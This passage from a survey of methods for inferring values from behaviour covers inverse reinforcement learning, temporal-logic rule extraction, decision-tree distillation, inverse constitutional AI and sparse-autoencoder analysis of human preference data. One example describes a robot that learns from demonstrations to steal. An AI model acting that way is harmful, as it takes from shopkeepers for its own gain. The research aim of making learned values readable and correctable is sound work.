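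LoRA is widely used, so an artefact of LoRA could still affect many real models, as well as experiments on values. In the forum discussion of Li and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether LoRA might have influenced their results too. Baines and colleagues partly answer this. They used LoRA for the examples but full training for the documents, and still found that the documents steered the model when the examples were ambiguous.

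### Writing a statement before training and after it

In the experiments with constitutions and charters, researchers wrote the statement first and then trained a model to fit it. Their success shows that text can help produce a value, but not that an analyst who had only the finished model could work out the text. This would probably be easy with the cheese models, since anyone who asked the first model about enough art and clothing would notice that it prefers cheap things. But the researchers built that model around a single idea, and a model that learned from thousands of people's kind acts might have no such idea to find.

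One test by Baines and colleagues comes close to measuring whether a learner can use a written rule it never saw demonstrated. They fine-tuned models on examples that illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses and left out the other two. Charter documents covering all seven raised the rate at which the largest model followed the missing clauses from 19% to 53%, and raised a smaller model's rate from 26% to 37%. This modest success relied partly on demonstrations, because many of the documents described dispatchers obeying the two clauses. When the team replaced those documents with descriptions that contained no such cases, the improvement shrank in both models.

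This result doesn't show that the two clauses were hard to state, because a model that trains on a text may know what it says and still not act on it, as the charter model's conversations showed. A courier holding the gardener's instructions can follow them more easily than one who read them months ago among thousands of other papers. To find out whether a statement is usable, researchers could put it in a second model's prompt, ask that model to follow it, and compare its choices with those of the model the statement describes. To also test whether the statement can be worked out from behaviour, they would have to keep the original constitution secret and have an analyst write the statement from the first model's choices alone.

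## Extracting formal rules from demonstrated behaviour

Engineers were trying to infer explicit rules from behaviour alone before anyone trained a language model on a constitution. They wanted rules that a person could check and a machine could follow, and they tried expressing them as logical formulas, decision trees, weights and program code.

### The complaint about inferred rewards

In 2016 Stuart Russell and two co-authors suggested that machines could learn human values through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, objected that people would struggle to read or correct what such a machine had learned. In one of their examples, a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 dollars to a customer. A shoplifter who gets caught loses 100 dollars. Buying the trinket leaves the customer 30 dollars better off. Stealing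 it is worth $60 - 100p$ dollars on average, where $p$ is the chance of getting caught, so a customer who cares only about money will steal whenever $p$ is below 0.3.

A robot that learns from such customers will learn to steal, whichever method it uses. Arnold and his co-authors argue that IRL in particular makes this mistake hard to fix. An inferred reward function contains no rule about theft that someone could look up and change, and a shopkeeper can't correct it by telling the robot that people have to pay. The reward function also doesn't help the robot explain its behaviour. If someone asks why it is standing in a queue, a good answer would be "I'm waiting for a ticket", but the reward function provides only a high score for standing there.

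This complaint doesn't apply to every reward function. The garden's two weights are easy to read and change, but only because somebody had already picked metres and flowers as the things to count. The complaint seems fair if the reward function is a table with a number for every situation and action, or a neural network that computes those numbers.

They also argued that an inferred reward can't represent some norms that extend over time. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, gives the example of rent, where whether you have to pay depends on whether you have already paid this month. A standard reward function doesn't depend on what happened earlier. The rule about turning the other way at the second fork caused the same problem. An engineer can work around this by adding "has paid this month" to the description of the situation. But Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and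 the Intentional Stance*, reply that an engineer who knows which fact to add practically knows the norm already. If she adds the robot's entire history to be safe, no situation ever occurs twice, so the robot can't apply what it learns in one situation to another.

One test of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) used a simulated care robot that should help a patient only while it has the patient's consent. At each step, the patient has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it, so the robot has to remember the latest signal. An IRL algorithm received 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. In each of 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of its steps.

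This is weaker evidence about memory than it looks, because the description of each situation included whether the robot had just given care. A robot could therefore follow the norm perfectly by obeying any new signal and otherwise repeating its last action, without remembering anything else. A reward function could give it a point for each such action, but the researchers let the algorithm attach weights only to the six possible situations, not to actions. In this world, the next situation depends only on the robot's action and on chance, so such a reward favours the same action everywhere. That would explain why the robot was wrong about half the time. The rent example is better, because an ordinary description of a tenant's situation doesn't show whether the rent is paid.

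### Searching for a formula

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, proposed inferring a logical formula instead of a reward function. They used *linear temporal logic*, which builds rules from true-or-false statements about each moment and from words such as "always", "next" and "until". For example, a rule for drivers might be that, always, if an ambulance is behind, you give way next:

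$$\mathsf{G}(\text{ambulance behind} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\ \text{give way})$$

Here $\mathsf{G}$ means "now and at every later step" and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step".

Their method needs the demonstrations, a list of true-or-false statements to build formulas from, and a model of how actions change the world. It scores each formula by the smallest number of steps that someone would have to delete from the record to make it obey the formula. It then subtracts the same number for an agent that acts at random. (They also give less weight to later steps, which I leave out of the example below.)

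Suppose a driver's record has ten steps. An ambulance is behind her at steps 3 and 7, and she gives way only at steps 4 and 8. A random driver gives way at half of all steps.

| Candidate rule | Deletions, demonstrator | Deletions, random driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always give way | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| If an ambulance is behind, give way next | 0 | 1 | −1 |
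| If a siren is sounding, give way next | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Lower scores are better. The rule "anything is allowed" fits the record perfectly but gets no credit, because random driving satisfies it too. The ambulance rule does better because a random driver ignores each of the two ambulances half the time. Deleting the step with the ambulance repairs each violation, so the random driver's record needs one deletion on average.

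The siren rule is just as short and fits the recorded drive exactly as well, if both ambulances had their sirens on and no other vehicle did. The two rules differ on an ambulance driving home with its siren off and a fire engine on its way to a fire, so recording more drives like the first one can't distinguish between them. Formulas are therefore ambiguous in the same way as reward functions, but an engineer can at least read the two candidate formulas and see which drive to record next.

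There are far too many formulas to try every one, so Kasenberg and Scheutz used genetic programming. The program keeps a population of 100 formulas and, over 50 generations, combines and alters those that do best. It favours formulas that score well and are short, and it returns every formula that no other formula beats on both. They ran it 20 times in each of two toy worlds.

In the simpler world, an agent can try to reach a good state but succeeds only one time in a hundred. When the program scored formulas by what had actually happened, 18 of the 20 runs returned a rule that nothing can satisfy, because the good state hardly ever occurred. When it scored them by what the demonstrator did in each situation, all 20 runs found the right rule, "always be in the good state". An analyst therefore has to know the demonstrator's odds of success to distinguish someone who keeps trying and failing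 from someone with no aim.

The other world contains a robot vacuum cleaner with a small battery. The demonstrator followed the rule "Keep vacuuming until the room is clean" as closely as its battery allowed. In all 20 runs, the program instead found "The room is always clean", which is shorter and leads to the same behaviour. This is false as a description of the demonstrations (Anscombe's detective's record), since the room was dirty at every recorded step. It makes sense only as a goal (Anscombe's shopping list) that the robot comes as close as possible to meeting.

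Kasenberg and Scheutz think the shorter rule is arguably the better description, and for that room this seems right. But if the robot also had a broom, "Keep vacuuming" would forbid it to sweep, while "The room is always clean" would not. The search was also slow, taking about nine hours on average for a world with 77 situations and three identical ten-step demonstrations. Kasenberg and colleagues later said their method could find the consent rule "in principle" but would take a long time in practice, so they never showed it doing so.

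Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, removed the need for a model of the world. Without one, an analyst can't calculate what a random agent would do, so the method needs another way to rule out a formula that permits everything. They prefer stricter formulas, which permit fewer behaviours. The strictest description would permit only the recorded behaviour, so they also limit the formula's length. Their algorithms return a formula that fits the recorded behaviour within that limit, and no other such formula is stricter.

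This doesn't separate the ambulance rule from the siren rule. A driver who ignores a silent ambulance breaks only the first, and a driver who ignores a fire engine's siren breaks only the second, so neither rule is stricter. Roy and colleagues leave such ties unresolved. They also cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can reliably identify the exact formula from examples of permitted behaviour alone, however many there are.

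### Trees, duties and code

A formula describes what the demonstrator did, but an engineer may want to describe what the learner picked up. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), by Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama, presents a method for this called VIPER. VIPER turns a trained neural network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

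VIPER starts with a network that already performs well and with estimates of how good each action is. It lets a decision tree play the game, records the situations the tree reaches, and looks up what the network would do in each. It then fits a new tree to the network's choices, giving more weight to situations where a wrong move would be especially harmful, and repeats the process. This weighting partly addresses Arora and Doshi's worry that a single crucial decision can matter more than many ordinary ones.

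The researchers tested VIPER on a version of the video game Pong, a simplified Pong and balancing a pole, and the trees did as well as the networks. They also proved that the tree for the simplified game never loses, which is much harder to prove about a network. However, the trees used quantities such as the ball's position rather than the image on the screen, so somebody had already chosen which quantities the trees could test.

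That decision affects how long the tree is. Suppose the robot will walk up to five extra metres to spare each flower. A tree that can test only the number of flowers and the extra metres needs a separate threshold for every number of flowers: five metres for one, ten for two, and so on. If the engineer lets it test extra metres *per flower*, it needs only one threshold. A value may therefore seem impossible to state briefly only because the analyst is using the wrong quantities.

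Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, looked for rules in ethicists' verdicts. Their program GenEth (2018) grew out of earlier work with Chris Armen on medical dilemmas, such as whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change her mind. Someone first scores each option on how far it satisfies or violates duties such as avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. An ethicist then picks the better option. The program starts with a very general rule and narrows it until it no longer covers any case in which the ethicist decided the other way. If the narrowed rule leaves out cases it should cover, the program adds another clause.

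The medical cases produced a rule that can be stated in one sentence. A health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and would either cause harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Nobody gave the program this moral principle, and a nurse could use it. But the nurse would have to judge whether the decision is fully autonomous, and that judgement was already included in the numbers the program received. Einhorn's formula similarly relied on doctors to record the features of biopsies.

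More recently, researchers have used language models to write the rules. In 2025, Silvia Sapora and colleagues published GRACE, a method that searches for reward functions written as code. A language model writes candidate programs, and an evolutionary search keeps and revises those that distinguish the expert's behaviour from other behaviour. The researchers tested GRACE in a simple simulated world and on tasks that involve using a phone, and report that the rewards were accurate enough to train good policies.

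Writing rules as code addresses both parts of the 2017 complaint, at least in principle. An engineer can read a program and change one line of it, and a program can keep track of whether the rent is paid. A language model can also propose concepts that no engineer thought to list. The new risk is that the names in a program may mislead its readers. A function called "is_considerate" might check only whether the robot is moving slowly, so engineers have to read the function's code as well as its name.

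### Weighing values that people have named

People often describe each other's values by naming a few and saying which matter most. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn such descriptions. People supply the names, such as "efficiency" and "sustainability", and the method learns what each name means in a particular domain and how much weight each agent gives that value.

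Their running example is a choice between two routes. The route through the city is quicker but congested, so it scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability. The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the totals are

$$\text{city: } 2(-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6 \qquad \text{highway: } 2(-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4$$

So she takes the highway, even though the city route is more efficient and efficiency counts double. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights should be interpreted with care because they depend on the units. If someone measured efficiency in units half as large, all its scores would double, and the same driver's weight on efficiency would be 1.

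To learn what efficiency means, the method needs experts who compare pairs of routes on efficiency alone and indicate *how much* better one is. The answer is a number between 0 and 1:

$$y = \frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + e^{A'}}$$

where $A$ and $A'$ are the two routes' scores. For the city route against the highway, $y$ is about 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. A neural network adjusts its own scores until they give the same numbers. If the experts indicated only which route was more efficient, the network could learn a gap of 3 points instead of 0.3. The weights 2 and 1 would then favour the city route, so they would no longer describe this driver. Few people could give such precise numbers, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each route on a scale and calculating $y$ from the ratings.

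Once the scores are in place, IRL finds the weights. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and calculates how a driver with those weights would behave. It then adjusts the weights until that driver would use each road as often as the real driver does.

The team tried this in two simulated worlds. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise weighs professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger). In the other, drivers cross a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The networks learned what each value means from 10,000 comparisons per value in the first world and 7,000 in the second. The team then checked how often the inferred and true values ranked two randomly chosen courses of action the same way. The table shows some of the 16 simulated agents.

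| World and values | True weights | Inferred weights | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire: professionalism, proximity | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Fire: professionalism, proximity | 1, 0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 99.4% |
| Roads: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| Roads: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
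| Roads: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The method inferred the firefighters' weights almost exactly, but it was less accurate for some of the drivers. The driver in the last row gives sustainability no weight, yet the method inferred a weight of about 0.15, most of it taken from efficiency. On these roads, fast routes also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save both. The inferred weights still led to the same routes, apart from ties.

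These figures show that the method can recover values of the form it assumes. The agents were simulated, and each maximised a weighted sum. The comparisons came from the true scores, not from people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also inferred the weights from the agents' exact policies instead of a limited number of observed trips. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results would carry over to real data. They have tried a related method on real people's choices, but not yet on sequences of choices.

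Learning what each value means was also easier in the road task than it sounds, because the networks' only inputs were the three quantities the team had used to define the values: fuel use for sustainability, travel time for efficiency, and a penalty that rises with speed for comfort. Each network only had to learn which input matched its value. The firefighting task was harder, because evacuating people always promotes proximity but may be unprofessional when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. Even there, the learned meanings gave the right ranking at least 98.7% of the time on average.

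The result is only partly usable as a statement. "Professionalism 0.4, proximity 0.6" is short enough for anyone to read, but a network with three hidden layers determines what counts as professionalism. A reader without the network has to rely on her own idea of professionalism.

The method also assumes that everyone in a society means roughly the same thing by the name of each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that fairness can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of the work. If two people disagree about this, the method may represent one of them as caring less about fairness when she understands it differently. GenEth makes the stronger assumption that a single set of principles holds for everyone.

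Fixed weights are another restriction, because a driver might generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in crowded districts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest using readable rules to select different weights in different contexts. Letting a second neural network combine the values would fit more kinds of people, but they note that nobody could then read off how much each value matters.

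### The vocabulary comes first

Most of these methods depend on people to decide beforehand what a rule can be about, and in some, people write the rules themselves. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, give a robot several goals in temporal logic, such as reaching a place quickly and keeping away from obstacles. Their method uses demonstrations to weight these goals, ranks the demonstrations by how well they satisfy the weighted goals, and assigns rewards to the situations and actions in them. Goals that the demonstrator satisfied better get more weight. If one demonstration satisfies three goals to degrees 3, 0 and 1, the goals get weights of about 67%, 9% and 24%. But a demonstrator in a nearly empty room will keep well away from obstacles without trying, so the weights may partly reflect which goals were easy.

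Kasenberg and colleagues concede that their method relies on a supplied list of statements, but reply that IRL usually relies on supplied features too. That is a good reply to someone who prefers reward functions, but it doesn't show that the method has found the value itself, because behaviour may fit a vocabulary that had nothing to do with producing it. In one of their experiments, for example, they gave simulated agents random rewards for standing on the 16 squares of a grid, so the agents followed no norm. They then searched for temporal-logic formulas that explained the agents' movements, and had a second agent follow each formula. In many of the 50 trials, this agent earned nearly as much reward as the original.

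Kasenberg and colleagues see this as a strength. They compare it to Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, which can work whether or not it has them. That seems reasonable for an observer's statement, since a courier can use the rule to predict the robot even if the robot doesn't contain it. But a formula's success shows only that the behaviour can be described in the chosen terms. The learner may not represent it in those terms.

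Fit is still evidence, especially on held-out cases, which the analyst sets aside while looking for the rule. With enough statements to combine, an analyst can find a formula that fits almost any record, but there is no reason to expect a formula that merely reproduces the record to be right about new cases. If a rule about metres and flowers predicts the robot's path in a hundred gardens not used to find the rule, then metres and flowers, or things that vary with them, must affect the path the robot takes.

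"Things that vary with them" is where the difficulty lies. Held-out cases usually come from the same source as the others, so whatever went together before still goes together. The siren rule will pass every test in a city where ambulances never drive in silence. Similarly, the inferred weights for the driver who cares nothing about sustainability agreed with her on 95% of new pairs, because those pairs came from the same roads. Suppose she moves to a region where the quick roads waste fuel, and has to choose between two equally comfortable routes:

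| Route | Time cost | Fuel cost | Total by true weights | Total by inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the hill | 1.0 | 3.0 | −0.67 | −0.89 |
| Through the valley | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.80 | −0.68 |

The driver will go over the hill, but a navigation system using the inferred weights will send her through the valley. Dawes warned of the same problem with formulas for human judges.

A better test would therefore use held-out cases in which the quantities in the vocabulary vary independently of one another and of anything else the analyst suspects of influencing the behaviour. If a rule keeps failing in similar situations, the analyst has probably left something out and can examine those situations to find it. If the rule fails only at random, a richer vocabulary is unlikely to help.

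## Extracting written principles from recorded choices

Language models can propose rules in ordinary words, without a vocabulary fixed in advance, and researchers have used them to look for the principles behind large collections of human choices. For each choice, a person reads two answers to the same request, usually both from language models, and picks the better one. Developers train language models on these choices, so they have a practical reason to ask what the models learn from them.

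A recorded choice resembles a demonstration, but the person who chooses doesn't produce the behaviour. When the gardener walks the path, her walk is an example to follow. Someone who picks the better of two poems may be unable to write either, and if both are bad, the winner isn't an example of a good poem. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training models with human feedback, developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two explanations is clearer. A recorded choice also includes the rejected option, whereas a demonstration leaves the learner to guess what else the person could have done.

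A choice between two answers can only reveal preferences about ways in which they differ. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, call a preference *measurable* if the two answers differ in the relevant respect, and *expressed* if that difference helps to predict which answer people pick. They compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, in which people were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and often differed in whether they addressed a controversial question at all. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model instructed to express diverse values, and they differed more in content. The same person could therefore seem to care about different things in the two datasets.

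### From choices to a list

In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, and developers train on its judgements. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. They start from the choices and look for a list, of limited length, that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. Their method has five steps:

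1. *Propose.* A language model reads one pair of answers, together with the person's pick, and suggests short rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair. A second prompt asks for rules that favour bad traits, since people's picks may follow those too.
2. *Cluster.* Software converts each rule into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups rules with similar numbers.
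3. *Remove duplicates.* The method keeps one rule from each group, at random.
4. *Test.* A language model applies each remaining rule to each pair. It outputs a vote for one of the answers, or "None" if the rule isn't relevant.
5. *Filter.* The method drops rules that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs or that don't help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

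A language model then receives the finished list and picks an answer in each pair, and the researchers count how many of its picks match the people's.

The team first tested the method on 30 invented pairs that followed three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, matched 87% of the choices with an extracted list and 38% without one. The lists often came close to the actual rules, so the method can find simple rules that a model has no reason to guess. However, the team used the same 30 pairs to extract the list and to test it.

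### Whether the list does the work

Real choices are harder to explain. AlpacaEval contains 648 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, each pair judged by four people. Findeis and colleagues used the majority's pick in each pair, extracted lists of principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. They also repeated the experiment with every choice reversed, so that the answer the majority had rejected was labelled as preferred.

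| GPT-4o's picks | Match with people's choices | Match with reversed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Without a list | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| With a list extracted from the choices | 68.5% | 66.4% |

GPT-4o matched people's choices slightly better without the list. Its developers had probably trained it on similar preferences, so it could do well while largely ignoring any list. A 68% match is therefore poor evidence that the list describes the choices.

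The reversed choices are a better test, because a model can match them only by going against its usual preferences. The list raised the match on these from 27% to 66%, but a model that always picked the answer it thought worse would have matched about 72%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can make a model act like an opposite character, even on pairs that the principles don't cover. If so, the list may have conveyed little more than "pick the bad one". The invented pairs are better evidence that a list can convey particular considerations, since no general attitude would lead a model to prefer lemon to raspberry.

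The result also depended on which model read the lists. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 39% of the reversed choices with GPT-4o's lists and 36% without them. Claude 3 Opus improved from 24% to 59% with one of the lists.

An extracted list can contain principles that the people who made the choices would probably never mention. On about 97% of pairs in PRISM and in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers of competing models, one answer fitted the description "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" better than the other. People picked that answer 57% to 58% of the time. Few would say they like overly long answers, and perhaps they don't, since longer answers may also contain more useful information. Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with the choices and may not have influenced them.

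### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles isn't yet a rule for making decisions. In their scheme, a *discoverer* proposes the principles, an *annotator* votes on each pair under each principle separately, and an *executor* combines the votes into a verdict. In the original method, a language model reads the whole list and outputs a verdict, so nobody can see how it settled conflicts between principles.

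Suppose someone asks when to plant tulip bulbs. Answer A is "In autumn", which is correct. Answer B gives six numbered steps for digging the hole and adding compost, but recommends planting in May. The list of principles has three entries, each with a track record on earlier choices.

| Principle | Right on earlier choices | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the more accurate answer | 70% | A |
| Prefer the more detailed answer | 60% | B |
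| Prefer the answer with numbered steps | 60% | B |

A *majority vote* gives B, by two to one. A *priority vote*, which follows the relevant principle with the best record, gives A. A statistician might weigh the votes by their records. If the principles make their mistakes independently, the first gives odds of $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.33$ in favour of A and the other two give combined odds of $(0.6/0.4)^2 = 2.25$ in favour of B, so A wins narrowly. If the first principle had been right 69% of the time, its odds would have been 2.23 and B would have won. The three sentences on the list are the same in every case. Someone given only those sentences would know what to look for in an answer but not which answer to pick, so the list isn't yet a usable statement.

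Clifford and colleagues measured how often this matters. They used pairs from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and six set-ups, each with a different language model (four from OpenAI, one from Google and one from DeepSeek). For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and set-up, they built a list of 30 principles by repeatedly adding whichever principle most improved the majority vote on the training pairs. They then tested several executors on new pairs, where guessing would match half the choices. The averages below are for the original method and a refined version that aims at better principles.

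| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Choices matched by a language model reading the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Choices matched by majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Choices matched by priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Agreement between the language model and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote gave different verdicts on more than a quarter of the pairs. Whenever they differed, one of them must have matched the person's choice. The averages imply that only the language model was right on about 15% of all pairs, and only the majority vote was right on about 11%. The language model therefore matched the person's choices more often, but not by enough to treat its reading of the principles as the correct one.

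The language model's small advantage may come entirely from its own preferences, which Clifford and colleagues point out it can use to fill gaps. GPT-4o did well on AlpacaEval without any list, which supports this explanation. A majority vote can use only the votes, so it better measures how much the written principles contribute.

A short rule for combining votes, such as "go with the majority", can also look long in the wrong format. Clifford and colleagues tried decision trees, the format VIPER used, but with the original principles the trees matched only 58.0% of the choices. They prove that a tree for a majority vote among $d$ principles, with $d$ odd, needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints. For 31 principles, that is 32,768, while a tree for a priority vote needs only 63.

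#### Readers who disagree about a single principle

An annotator also has to interpret each principle. To test how much interpretations vary, Clifford and colleagues gave the same 60 original principles to all six models. When two models both treated a principle as relevant to a pair, their votes on which answer it favoured matched 72% of the time, or 73% with refined principles. When a single model judged the same principles again, its votes matched its earlier ones about 81% of the time.

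Clifford and colleagues conclude that the text of a principle doesn't fully determine its meaning, because models interpret it differently. The comparison supports this, but the effect is smaller than it appears from the 72% figure. A single model contradicts itself on about 19% of votes, and switching to another model adds only eight or nine points of disagreement. Much of the disagreement is inconsistency that would remain even if every model understood the principle the same way.

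Different models can also produce quite different lists of principles from the same choices. On PRISM, the list from DeepSeek's model included principles about understanding the user's concern and focusing on relationships. The list from GPT-4o mini included principles that favour inviting the user to say more or giving practical advice about cash flow. A language model matched 65.7% of new choices when it used the first list and 66.0% when it used the second. The same choices can therefore fit more than one list of principles, just as they can fit more than one reward function.

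### What better wording changes

Many of the original principles were too narrow to be useful. One on a sample list was to prefer answers with more specific hashtags, a rule that may describe a single choice perfectly but not apply to the next one. When DeepSeek's model extracted principles from AlpacaEval, the typical principle applied to only about two of the 520 training pairs, and at least half of the 30 principles were right every time they applied. On new pairs, the principles' average accuracy was 59%.

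The refined method tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs before accepting it. It typically discards principles that apply to fewer than 2% to 4% of the pairs or are right less than 55% of the time. If a principle is right between 55% and 65% of the time, the discoverer receives examples of its successes and failures and rewrites it. Rewriting seems to help beyond filtering alone, since majority votes among rewritten principles matched more choices than votes among principles that were only filtered.

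Many refined principles contain exceptions. One is to prefer concrete details unless the user asks for a short or simple answer. Dancy expected such exceptions to continue with no obvious end, but here a few of them helped modestly. They made the majority vote almost as good as the language model, and the two executors agreed on five more pairs in every hundred. The language model itself improved by only one point, so the better wording mainly reduced how much was left to the executor's judgment.

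These disagreements resemble the point McDowell took from Wittgenstein, that no rule fixes its own application. A list of principles doesn't determine how to combine them or how every reader will vote on each one. But that point applies equally to "add 2", which people follow in nearly perfect agreement, so no rate of agreement could confirm or refute it. Clifford and colleagues measured how often readers differ, and better wording reduces part of that disagreement. Adding "go with the majority" to the list would make executors agree completely, provided they start from the same votes. Getting different models to cast the same votes is harder, since refinement raised their agreement by less than one point.

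### Features with weights attached

Another approach writes down how the considerations combine, as well as the considerations themselves. Movva and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns to describe each input with a few features from a longer list. They convert each answer in a pair into numbers that represent its content, then subtract one set from the other. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis".

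A formula combines the features into a score for the first answer:

$$\text{score} = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \dots + \beta_{32} z_{32}$$

Here $z_1$ is how much more of feature 1 the first answer has than the second, and $\beta_1$ is a weight fitted to people's choices. This is the same kind of weighted sum as the gardener's reward function, but nobody had to name its features in advance, as someone did with metres and flowers. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder (2025)* describes a reward model that also uses such features.

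The method found preferences that developers would want to know about. In Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, after controlling for length. Many of the refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities hardly changed. The method had therefore described a feature of the data that affects what a model learns.

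The features also partly match the reasons people wrote for their choices in Community Alignment. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one active feature, compared with 33% for the same number of inactive features. The method never used the explanations, so the match is independent evidence that the features capture some of what people think they care about.

However, the descriptions are less precise than the formula. A language model's judgements based on a feature's description correlated with the feature's actual values at only .33 on average, and about 20 of the 32 descriptions in each collection passed the team's test. Someone with the descriptions and weights but not the network would therefore compute rather different scores. The firefighters' inferred weights had the same limitation.

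A short description can also mislead about when a preference applies. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggest that participants may have disliked irrelevant advice, rather than being indifferent to the environment. Someone who asked for an elegant outfit for a formal event received advice about renting clothes to reduce waste, and preferred the answer about outfits. Three quarters of the participants also described their politics as centrist or left-leaning, which makes indifference a less likely explanation. If so, a model that learned "avoid sustainability" would wrongly avoid the subject even when someone asked about it.

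### The unexplained third

With either kind of principles, Clifford and colleagues' language model failed to match about a third of the choices. How bad this is depends on how predictable the choices are. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people would pick the same answer. No single list of principles could then be expected to match more than 70% of individual choices. Guessing would match 50%, so a list that matched 65% would have gained 15 of the 20 available percentage points. If 90% of people would pick the same answer, the same list would have gained only 15 of 40.

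None of the three teams reports how often two people agree about the same pair, so their results don't show which case is closer to the truth. Movva and colleagues provide some evidence from a *black-box* reward model, a network that predicts choices without explaining them. Trained on Community Alignment, it predicted 68.6% of new choices correctly, and a larger one, with 8 billion adjustable numbers instead of 3 billion, predicted 68.7%. Both networks missed nearly a third of the choices even though they didn't have to fit what they learned into a short list, so much of what the short lists miss may be unpredictable from the answers. This is only suggestive, because Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, and a better network might find patterns that both of theirs missed.

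They also compared the black-box models with the 32 features. Their measure is how often a model gives a higher score to a pair of answers in which people preferred the first than to a pair in which they preferred the second. Guessing gives .5.

| Collection | 32 features | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | .700 | .716 |
| HH-RLHF | .587 | .789 |
| Average of five collections | .672 | .766 |

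On LMArena, the features captured nearly everything that the black-box model could predict. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless answers, they captured less than a third of the black-box model's improvement over guessing. The model predicted the rest, so it can't be noise. Some of it may depend on the user's request, because the features described only the answers.

Disagreement among people accounts for another part. Findeis and colleagues extracted lists for two groups in PRISM, one that tended to prefer concise answers and one that tended to prefer more detailed ones. The first group's list matched 77% of that group's choices but only 38% of the other group's. This is an extreme case, because the team picked groups with unusual preferences and tested each list on the same choices it was extracted from. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found the strongest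 disagreement over layout. Most people preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each person their own weight for this feature improved predictions by only about one point on the same measure, so differences over layout explain little of what is missing.

Noise and disagreement affect whether values can be stated in different ways. If a person would choose differently tomorrow for no reason, there is nothing further to describe. If two people consistently want different things, a single list of principles will fail to describe both, but a separate list for each might succeed. Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking several people to judge the same pairs of options, then asking each of them again a few weeks later.

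## Asking language models what they have learned to value

An analyst can extract principles from choices without consulting whoever made them, but if a language model made the choices, it is also easy to ask the model. It is hard to know how far to trust a fluent answer, because language models train on many descriptions of people's tastes and of AI assistants. A model could use these to give a plausible account of its values without any information about its own behaviour. Researchers therefore need cases in which they know the true answer and nobody could guess it.

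### Reporting random weights

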